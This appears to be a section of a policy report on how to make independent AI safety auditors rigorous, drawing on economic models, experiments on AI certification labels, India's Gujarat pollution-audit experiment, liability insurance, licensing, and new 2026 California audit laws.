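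Even when everyone can see an auditor's record, the auditor can benefit from being less than fully accurate. *Two-sided reputation in certification markets* (Bouvard and Levy, 2013) models a certifier that wants as many clients as possible. Good sellers want an accurate certifier, while bad sellers want one that customers trust but that might miss their faults.

In an example based on the model, 40 of 100 developers have safe systems, each worth 100 to customers. Each safe developer could instead put its system to another use, and the values of these uses are spread evenly from 0 to 100. Unsafe developers have no alternative. The auditor charges 10 in advance, and everyone knows how accurate it is.

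| Unsafe systems the auditor catches | Safe clients | Unsafe clients | Price of a certified system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 36 | 0 | 100 |
| 80% | 22 | 60 | 65 |
| 70% | 12 | 60 | 40 |
| 60% | 6 | 45 | 25 |

An auditor that catches every unsafe system has 36 clients, while one that catches 80% has 82. The number peaks at about 87 clients when the auditor catches roughly 87%. An auditor with a reputation for catching everything could therefore gain clients by becoming a little careless. One that catches only 60% has 51 clients and has good reason to improve. Its certificate is worth so little that unsafe developers only just recover the fee on average, so some of them don't apply.

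Bouvard and Levy find that competition weakens certifiers' incentive to be inaccurate if each seller can use only one certifier. Safe developers then go to the most accurate certifier, and unsafe ones have to follow, since no customer trusts a certificate that only unsafe developers hold. If sellers can hold several certificates, the incentive gets stronger. All the certifiers then serve the same clients, and each has a reason to be more lenient to make up for the others' accuracy.

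The result depends heavily on the fee being fixed. If the auditor in the example could choose its fee, it could charge 50, catch every unsafe system, and earn 1,000 from 20 clients. That is more than the 870 it could earn at a fee of 10, and it could not earn more than 1,000 at any fee by being less accurate. So a public record is less likely to make auditors careless if accurate auditors can charge more. A standard that set a single price for all audits under it would remove that protection.

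In American accounting, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a regulator that Congress created in 2002 after the Enron scandal, inspects audit firms and publishes faults it finds in individual audits. It keeps its criticism of a firm's quality controls private if the firm fixes the problems within a year.

Studies disagree about whether clients pay attention to regulators' inspection reports on audit firms. *Auditing the Auditors* (Lennox and Pittman, 2010) found no sign that American companies used the reports to choose an auditor, although companies had responded to the reviews that audit firms wrote about each other under the earlier system. *Regulatory Oversight and Auditor Market Share* (Aobdia and Shroff, 2017) found that inspected firms outside the United States gained clients from uninspected competitors after their reports appeared. Clients may respond more to the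 fact that a firm was inspected than to the findings. If so, an inspection would still be useful to an unknown AI audit firm.

### How people used disclosed quality

In *When Life Gives You AI*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) tested whether people choose better AI systems when they learn something about quality. The experiment doesn't involve auditors, but it is closer to Akerlof's market than the surveys on trust are, because participants earned money by choosing well.

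The 330 participants each made 30 decisions about whether skin images showed cancer, whether to approve loan applications and whether hotel reviews were genuine. For each decision they could rely on their own judgement or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems, and they earned 30 coins for a correct answer. Good systems were right 90% of the time. The paper describes the accuracy of bad systems inconsistently, but its payoffs imply a figure of 15%. The researchers expected people to be right about 55% of the time on their own.

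Three, six or nine of the ten systems were bad, depending on the group. At each level, one group of 50 participants saw only the systems' names, and another also saw an accuracy score. That score was only partly informative, because a third of the bad systems scored as high as the good ones. A seventh group, of 30 participants, had nine bad systems and saw the accuracy score plus a data-quality score, which identified the one good system with certainty.

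| Share of bad systems | Expected gain per delegated decision, names only | Expected gain per delegated decision, accuracy shown | Measured benefit of showing accuracy, per ten decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3.75 coins | 7.7 coins | 36.4 coins |
| 60% | −3 coins | 3 coins | 23.8 coins |
| 90% | −9.75 coins | −6.4 coins | 8.0 coins, not statistically significant |

The expected gains from delegating rather than deciding alone follow from the payoffs and accuracies stated in the paper's text. The paper's table gives somewhat different figures for the 30% and 90% markets, but the signs are the same. In the 60% market, showing accuracy should turn delegation from a losing choice into a profitable one.

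When bad systems weren't too common, the scores helped participants about as the theory predicts. A benefit of 36.4 coins is a little more than one extra correct answer in ten. Participants who saw the scores delegated to better systems, but not more often. With scores, participants in the 60% market did almost as well as those in the 30% market did without them, so partial disclosure nearly made up for twice as many bad systems.

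People were much worse at judging the market as a whole. Those who saw only names overestimated the number of bad systems when there were few and underestimated it when there were many, and they learned little over 30 rounds. In the 90% market, participants without full information still delegated about a third of their decisions, even though they could expect to lose by doing so. Participants made these errors despite finding out after every decision whether the answer was right, which buyers of safety audits almost never do.

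Full disclosure had the largest effect, a benefit of 91.4 coins per ten decisions compared with showing only names. But participants delegated only 58% of their decisions when they could be sure of finding a system that was right 90% of the time. This cost them an average of 147 coins over the whole experiment. Erlei and colleagues suggest overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and lingering distrust of AI as possible reasons. Better information about auditors might also fail to persuade some customers to use certified systems, even when they would benefit.

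The experiment covers only the buyers' side of the market. Prices were fixed and sellers couldn't leave, so it can't show whether disclosure brings careful sellers back, which is the main question in Akerlof's model. The scores were also truthful by design, and participants were told how often a bad system would have a high score, which customers in the market for AI audits have to work out for themselves.

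### Labels that only look informative

An AI certification label can raise customers' trust without giving them any evidence about the audit behind it. In *Beyond Black Boxes*, de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments on labels for fictional AI systems, such as one that screens job applications. Participants used seven-point scales to rate their trust in the systems and their intention to use them.

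In the first experiment, with 128 participants, a simple label raised the intention to use the system by 1.1 points. The second experiment, with 232 participants, added a label that listed seven requirements for trustworthy AI, which raised trust in the system's competence by about half a point more than the simple label did. But the list doesn't show how carefully anyone checked the requirements, so a lax auditor could print the same list and benefit as much as a rigorous one.

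The third experiment had 846 participants, mostly in the United Kingdom, and compared people who had seen a labelled system with people who hadn't. Those who had seen one rated an unlabelled system about 0.3 points lower on both competence and intention to use it. They treated the absence of a label as bad news, which is a weak form of the inference that unravelling depends on. The description made this inference easier by stating that the second system had no certificate, whereas a vendor's website would simply not mention it. The effect also disadvantages a small developer that has a safe system but can't afford an audit.

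Other experiments have found smaller effects or none. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) reviews earlier research and finds mixed results, including a study in which labels had no effect on trust, perhaps because participants didn't know what they meant. It also describes a theory that labels stop helping once people consider a system trustworthy enough. The studies use different labels, systems and participants, so differing results are unsurprising. None of the experiments with labels tested whether people could tell a rigorous certificate from a lax one, which a careful auditor needs customers to do.

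### Confidentiality and security

Developers have good reasons to object to publication, because a report can reveal how a competitor might copy a model or an attacker might get past its safeguards. But the auditor's name, the length of the audit and the level of access are of little use to a competitor or an attacker, so security is a weak reason to keep them secret. It is a much better reason to delay publishing a detailed finding until the developer has fixed the fault.

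If reports can be redacted, customers can't tell whether a missing passage contained a trade secret or a bad result. This is the same problem Dye described, but with redacted reports instead of missing ones. Suppose 60 of 100 reports are favourable and 40 are not. If the main findings are redacted in 12 of the favourable reports, to protect secrets, and in all 40 unfavourable ones, a redacted report has only a 23% chance of being favourable, and customers would be right to avoid the system. If 48 of the favourable reports need redaction, the chance rises to 55%, close to the 60% for reports in general. A bad result is therefore easier to hide when more favourable reports are redacted.

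An auditor can reduce the ambiguity without revealing the secret if it is free to say what kind of evidence is missing and how much that weakens its conclusion. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI works partly this way, but customers have to trust Apollo to resist redactions that would only hide a bad result. A third party, such as an insurer or a regulator, could check the redactions by reading the full report under a duty of secrecy. A developer with a good report and real secrets should welcome this check, because otherwise customers can't tell its redactions from those of a developer hiding a bad result.

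## Payment, liability and licensing where disclosure is not enough

Even when audit reports are public, a developer can still choose its auditor, pay it and replace it the next year, so an auditor that reports bad news may lose work. Governments, funders and insurers can change these incentives by deciding who pays the auditor, making it bear some of the cost of the faults it misses, or barring weak auditors from working. The best evidence that such changes help comes from a field experiment with pollution auditors in India. For AI auditors, there are theoretical models, proposals and some laws that are too new to have shown results.

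### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, heavily polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visits in three seasons, measures pollutants in air and waste water, and sends its report to the factory and the state's pollution regulator. Auditors needed technical degrees and a certificate renewed every two years, and the regulator could disqualify them for false reports. But factories chose and paid their auditors. A proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind, would have cost about 40,000 rupees. The average fee was about 24,000, so some auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

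Working with the regulator, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement on 473 factories over two years. About half the factories, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the others, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central fund.
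- Engineering colleges repeated a fifth of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The colleges also repeated some of the readings auditors had taken under the old system. For particles in chimney smoke, the auditors had reported that 93% of factories met the legal limit, including 73% just below it. The colleges found only 19% just below the limit and 59% above it. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a factory complied. The new system reduced such false readings by about 80%.

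About six months after the last audits, pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the new system (a standard deviation measures the usual spread between readings). J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from the research network behind the study, reports a 28% reduction. The reduction came mostly from water pollution at the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely rose. When the researchers capped a few extreme readings, the effect shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

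More honest audits led only the worst factories to clean up, because the others were unlikely to face a serious penalty. The regulator threatened to close factories or cut off their power in fewer than 10% of cases when a reading was up to 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% when it was over ten times the limit.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under the old and new rules at the same time. These firms reported more violations under the new rules, so the problem was mostly moral hazard rather than a shortage of competent auditors, and replacing the firms would have achieved little.

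The experiment can't show how much each of the four changes contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the bonus helped. But the bonus alone doesn't explain the auditors' honesty, because Duflo and colleagues estimate that doing the work properly cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more per audit, and the auditor could lose at most 17,500 rupees in accuracy pay. Auditors probably also feared losing their certificates or future assignments. The researchers tentatively put the new system's cost at $1,300 per factory and its benefits at $7,300.

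### A common fund for AI assessors

The pooled funding that Anthropic favours in the long term would stop developers from rewarding lenient auditors, but it wouldn't by itself give auditors a reason to be rigorous. Suppose a rigorous audit costs 30 and a lax one 2, and the fund pays 35 for either. A lax auditor saves 28 per audit. If the fund repeats one audit in five and always recognises lax work, deterring it requires a penalty of at least 140, or four fees. Refusing to pay for the lax audit wouldn't be enough, but excluding the auditor from future work might be.

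Repeating an AI audit is also harder than measuring the same chimney's emissions twice, because two careful teams can attack the same model and find different faults. A second audit would reveal tests that the first auditor fabricated or skipped, but it would be less useful for judging the first auditor's skill.

The fund could measure auditors' skill by planting faults. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical paper by Rahman (2012), in which an employer secretly changes something and checks whether the monitor reports it. Suppose an auditor receives a system with five hidden faults. An auditor that finds 80% of such faults has a 94% chance of finding at least three, while one that finds 20% has a 6% chance. The fund would have results within weeks instead of waiting years for real failures. But it could only plant faults that somebody had already thought of, and the method would work only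 if the auditor didn't recognise the system as a test.

Random assignment may also suit frontier AI less well than factories. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms, but only a handful of groups have assessed the largest AI developers from the inside. An assessor needs time to learn how a developer works, and Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year in such cases.

A fund that paid only salaries would leave assessors dependent on developers for computing power. METR used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI to investigate the Hugging Face incident, according to the California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI*, a collection of press reports. The analysis also relied on a model from the same family as the one that took part in the attack.

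The developer would also still control access. Gujarat could close a factory or cut off its water and electricity if it failed to submit an audit, but an AI developer could leave a voluntary scheme if it disliked its assigned assessor. Gujarat extended random assignment to the whole state in 2015, and software now assigns the auditor while the factory pays a fixed fee. This suggests the client can keep paying if it has no influence over who is paid or how much. J-PAL gives no figures for the larger scheme's effect on pollution.

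### Paying auditors whose quality nobody can see

The Gujarat regulator could measure an auditor's accuracy. In *Both eyes open*, Bova et al. (2024) use a model with 50 auditors and 50 AI companies to study how a government should pay AI auditors if it can't tell good ones from bad.

In the model, auditors first choose whether to invest in better methods. A rigorous auditor, which does invest, loses 1 per company it audits because its clients' fees don't cover the cost. A lax auditor breaks even. In the main example, a rigorous auditor has a 60% chance of catching an unsafe company, while a lax one never catches any. Companies see which kind of auditor they have and then decide how safely to work.

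The companies race each other in pairs for a prize worth 100 per unit of time. If both work safely, each expects half of that minus a safety cost of 1, or 49. A company that skips safety works 1.5 times as fast and beats a safe rival, but has a 60% chance of a disaster that leaves it with nothing. It still expects 0.4 × 1.5 × 100 = 60, which is more than 49, so it takes the risk. Its rival reasons the same way, and when both skip safety, each expects 30.

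A rigorous auditor can prevent this outcome. It slows any unsafe company it catches to half the speed of a safe one, which reduces the expected reward for cutting corners against a safe rival from 60 to 44. That is less than 49, so companies choose to be safe. (The paper's printed payoff table omits the speed advantage from the entry behind the 60 and the 44. The figures here include it because the paper's thresholds require it.)

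The government therefore wants rigorous auditors and has to cover their loss. It could pay a bounty for each unsafe company an auditor catches, or pay every auditor and take the money back if it discovers an unsafe company that the auditor missed. The table shows what an auditor expects to earn when the payment is 1.2.

| How companies behave | Bounty, rigorous auditor | Bounty, lax auditor | Pay unless a miss comes to light, rigorous auditor | Pay unless a miss comes to light, lax auditor |
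|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only if the auditor is rigorous | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The bounty never makes rigour worthwhile, because a rigorous auditor deters the behaviour it would earn money for finding. A bigger bounty doesn't help. With a bounty of 5, a rigorous auditor could expect to earn 2 while companies were unsafe, but once it had invested in better methods, companies would behave well and it would lose 1. Bova et al. add that auditors who rely on bounties for income might exaggerate what they find. They also warn that a reputation system could have the same effect as a bounty if auditors earned trust mainly by exposing clients.

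The second scheme supports rigorous auditors as long as companies respond to them and the payment is more than 1, the amount a rigorous auditor loses. This support can break down if companies become safe out of habit, because lax auditors then keep the payment too and earn 1.2 instead of 0.2. Auditors then become lax, and companies can drift back to cutting corners. In the paper's simulations, many but not all auditors become rigorous.

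The government could make rigorous auditing profitable even when companies are always unsafe, but this would take a payment of about 2.8. A payment that large risks over-regulation. If the chance of disaster is only 10%, two companies that skip safety each expect a payoff of 67.5, compared with 49 if both are safe, so auditors who slow them down do harm by the model's measure. With a payment of 1.2, rigorous auditing is unprofitable in such a market and auditors mostly give it up, which limits the harm. In the model, a government regulator that is always rigorous deters more of the dangerous behaviour, but it also still slows companies when the risk is low.

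The basic model in Bova et al. counts only the companies' own losses from a disaster. When they add large harms to outsiders, over-regulation is no longer an important concern and higher payments become justifiable.

The scheme's main weakness is that the government must find out what auditors miss. In the table, every miss is discovered. If only one in ten were, a lax auditor would usually keep its money, and the payment would have to be more than 10 to make rigour worthwhile. AI failures that customers never notice would make the scheme expensive or useless. Laws requiring companies to report incidents could therefore improve auditors' incentives as well as inform the public.

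### An auditor's warranty

An auditor can also stake its own money on its work. In the bank example, a rigorous audit is worth 100 and costs 70, while a lax one is worth 20 and costs 10. The chance of a serious failure within a year is 2% after a rigorous audit and 10% after a lax one.

Suppose an auditor promises to pay the bank 1,000 if the system fails within the year. The promise costs a rigorous auditor 20 on average and a lax one 100. If the bank believes the auditor is rigorous, it will pay 120, the value of the audit plus the expected compensation. A rigorous auditor then keeps 120 − 70 − 20 = 30. A lax auditor that made the same promise would keep 120 − 10 − 100 = 10, the same as it earns by selling a lax audit for 20. If the promise is slightly larger, a lax auditor earns less by pretending to be rigorous than by admitting it is lax, so the bank can trust that an auditor offering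 it is rigorous.

The warranty works without a regulator, and the rigorous auditor loses nothing by it on average. But the auditor has to be able to pay. If it has only 500 and would close after a failure, the bank will pay 110 and a lax auditor would keep 50, so lax auditors would offer the warranty too. If banks notice only half of all failures, the promised payment must be twice as large. Many systems may also fail at once. An auditor with 100 clients would collect 12,000 in fees but owe 100,000 if all the clients' systems shared a fault that it had missed.

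A warranty also gives the client less reason to be careful. A bank that would receive 1,000 after a failure might monitor its agent less closely, so the auditor would want to exclude failures that the bank caused. But each exclusion gives a lax auditor another way to dispute a payment it owes.

### Insurers with money at stake

Insurers have more capital than most auditors and can spread their risks. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes that governments require AI developers to carry liability insurance, so that insurers risk their own money on their judgment of a developer's safety.

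Liability insurance priced by audit quality could make a developer want a rigorous audit even if its customers never read the report. Suppose a failure would lead to claims of 1,000 and, as in the warranty example, the failure rate is 2% after a rigorous audit and 10% after a lax one. An insurer that breaks even charges 20 after the rigorous audit and 100 after the lax one. The rigorous audit costs the developer 60 more but saves it 80 in premiums. The insurer has to know which auditors are rigorous, but it is better placed to judge this than a single customer because it can compare claims from many clients.

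The incentive weakens if the insurance covers only part of the harm. With cover of 500, a rigorous audit saves the developer 40 in premiums, which no longer justifies the audit's extra cost of 60. The worst harms from AI could exceed what any insurer can pay, and harms that nobody traces to a particular system lead to no claims. Insurance is therefore better suited to harms such as a customer-service agent leaking data than to catastrophes.

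Insurers must also be willing to offer cover. ElevenLabs's policy shows that testing and insurance are sometimes combined, but not that insurers charge less after a better audit. To find out, a researcher would need to compare the premiums of similar companies with different auditors.

### What auditors see but can't prove

Making auditors liable for bad work can change what they look for. Arruñada (2026), in *Observable but not verifiable*, argues that courts and inspectors push auditors to rely on evidence they can prove later rather than on judgement. The paper is about financial audits, especially of banks, and synthesises existing theory.

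In one of his examples, a company with a bank loan has borrowed up to its limit, pays its suppliers late and has just lost an important customer. The bank's auditor can see that the loan is in trouble, but the company hasn't missed a payment, so the auditor can't yet prove a loss to an outsider. If the auditor risks a lawsuit or a bad inspection for anything it can't document, it will probably wait. Auditors of other banks wait for the same kind of proof, so bad news that could have come out gradually comes out all at once.

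An AI assessor could face the same choice. It might notice that staff avoid certain questions, or that a model behaves oddly in a way nobody can reproduce, but a list of completed tests would be easier to defend in court than a warning based on such signs. If assessors all waited for the same test result before issuing a warning, several developers' certificates could also lose credibility at once.

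This objection applies more to some forms of liability than to others. In a negligence case, the court considers whether the auditor followed proper procedures, so auditors benefit from keeping thorough files. The warranty in the bank example pays out whenever the system fails, so the auditor benefits from acting on a well-founded suspicion even when it can't prove the problem exists. Gujarat's bonus also depended on whether readings were accurate, not on the paperwork behind them.

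Arruñada would still require proof, because without it courts couldn't tell an honest mistake from negligence. He points to confidential channels as one way to use what auditors know but can't prove. In the European Union, a bank's auditors must report certain matters to its supervisor, which can act on information the auditors couldn't publish. AI assessors could report to a regulator in the same way if their contracts with developers allowed it.

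### What a licence adds

Disclosure helps clients avoid the worst auditors, but a minimum standard for licences removes those auditors from the market, so it can also protect clients who don't read reports. Even an imperfect licence can keep rigorous auditors in the market. Suppose only half of the auditors in the bank example are rigorous, so banks pay at most 60 and the rigorous auditors leave. Now the government introduces a licensing exam that all rigorous auditors and 40% of lax ones pass. About 71% of licensed auditors are then rigorous, so banks will pay 77 and the rigorous auditors can stay.

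The margin is small, though. If the licence adds 8 to the cost of each audit, a rigorous auditor needs to be paid 78 and leaves the market after all. The exam also removes a cheap option that some clients would knowingly have bought, since even a lax audit is worth 10 more to a bank than it costs.

A licensing exam doesn't prevent moral hazard. Gujarat's auditors had the required degrees and certificates but still reported false readings until their incentives changed. Licensing also does little to prevent audit shopping if developers can choose the most lenient licensed auditor.

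### The new audit laws

California passed two laws on AI auditors in September 2026. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) collects the successive versions of one of them. Under an early version, courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified system had taken reasonable care, unless the injured person showed otherwise. Legislators later removed that rule, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed the rewritten bill on 9 September. AI Frontiers instead reports that the bill failed. It describes a similar protection, which would have shielded developers from lawsuits if they met the standards of an accredited private organisation.

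The enacted text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, contains no liability shield. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, a legal commentary, describes the exact meaning of this phrase as unclear but says courts may count an audit in the company's favour.

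The difference affects auditors' incentives. Suppose the developer of an unsafe system expects to pay 40 in damages, or 10 with a certificate. An auditor that passes every system is then worth 30 to the developer, while one that passes only a fifth of unsafe systems is worth 6. A strong shield would therefore have increased demand for lenient auditors, even among developers whose customers ignored certificates. Under the enacted wording, a court can still consider the audit's quality.

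SB 813 lets the state's Government Operations Agency designate auditors with proven expertise as independent verification organisations (IVOs). Auditors don't have to apply, and developers don't have to hire an IVO. A developer may choose and pay its IVO, but payment can't depend on the result. This prevents the developer from paying only if it passes, as happens in the ratings model, but an IVO could still favour a developer to get more work next year. IVOs must report each year on their methods and changes in their funding, but they don't have to publish their findings or how many clients they pass.

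The second law, AB 1405, bars unregistered people from selling AI audits in California from 2029 if a company needs the audit to comply with state law. Many voluntary certificates therefore probably fall outside it. Auditors may not review their own earlier work or have financial interests that would impair their objectivity. Their reports must describe the audit's scope, results and limitations. To register, auditors supply their qualifications and procedures. Mondaq mentions no exam, so the register resembles disclosure more than a licence.

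Another new California law, SB 1119, will create demand for audits. It requires independent child-safety audits of companies that run companion chatbots, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*.

| Law or bill | Status | Main provision |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Signed September 2026 | Optional state designation for expert auditors |
| California AB 1405 | Signed September 2026 | Compulsory registration for auditors who do legally required work |
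| California SB 1119 | Signed September 2026 | Compulsory child-safety audits for companion chatbots |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted | Compulsory audits from 2028 |
| Connecticut pilot | Enacted spring 2026 | Up to five approved IVOs, whose certificates help a company in court without fully protecting it |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | Introduced in the House in July 2026 | The largest developers must hire licensed IVOs, which report to federal overseers |

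Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, defended it by saying that "we cannot expect industry to simply grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both auditor laws, arguing that California would set its own rules while national and international standards were still developing. OpenAI supported both laws and called for mandatory national requirements. Such support doesn't necessarily mean that the rules are weak or that the company is selfless, because a developer can gain from rules that also bind its less careful rivals.

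On 18 September Newsom ordered the agency to publish the criteria for IVOs by 1 May 2027, eight months earlier than the law required. (Mondaq's commentary gives both that date and 1 December 2027 for the opening of the auditor register.) He also ordered recommendations by 16 November 2026, prepared with national experts, on whether IVOs should work inside frontier AI companies and check their safety frameworks and risk assessments. Such checks would address a gap in SB 813, which sets standards for auditors but gives them no right of access.

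### The dispute over private verifiers

Laws like these draw on an idea that Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark of Anthropic call regulatory markets. The government sets safety targets and licenses private regulators, and AI companies must hire one of them. Fathom promotes a voluntary version in which participating companies receive some protection from lawsuits. Supporters argue that legislators understand AI less well than developers do, and that fixed rules soon become outdated, while competing private verifiers could update their methods faster.

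AI Frontiers objects that developers would usually choose and pay their verifier, giving it a reason to be lenient. Scholl, in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, argues that verifiers would do the minimum the government demands and compete on speed and cost. He notes that credit rating agencies had government approval too, and that the accountants of FTX, a failed cryptocurrency exchange, faced a fine of just $745,000. He also doubts that customers would insist on strict verifiers. People who buy a building want it to be fireproof because they would lose it in a fire, but much of the harm from an AI system may fall on people other than the customer.

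These are strong objections to a market in which a verifier's income depends on pleasing developers, but they don't show that private auditors always fail. Gujarat's auditors were private too, and they became much more honest. Scholl acknowledges that regulators could assign verifiers at random, but thinks this would destroy the competition that is supposed to improve their methods. Gujarat's auditors could earn more by being more accurate than others, which suggests a way to preserve competition. A government could give more assignments to AI auditors that found more planted faults. Unlike the bounty in Bova et al.'s model, this reward wouldn't disappear when developers behaved well. But the government would need enough expertise to plant convincing faults, and its lack of expertise is the main argument for private verifiers.

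Hadfield and Clark's verifiers can also lose their licences if their clients miss the government's targets. Like the payment that the government takes back in Bova et al.'s second scheme, this threat depends on the government finding out about failures. The government must also be willing to revoke licences. Scholl notes that governments have deliberately avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few would be left. AI verifiers could soon be in the same position. Connecticut's pilot allows no more than five, so disqualifying one would remove at least a fifth of the state's approved verifiers.
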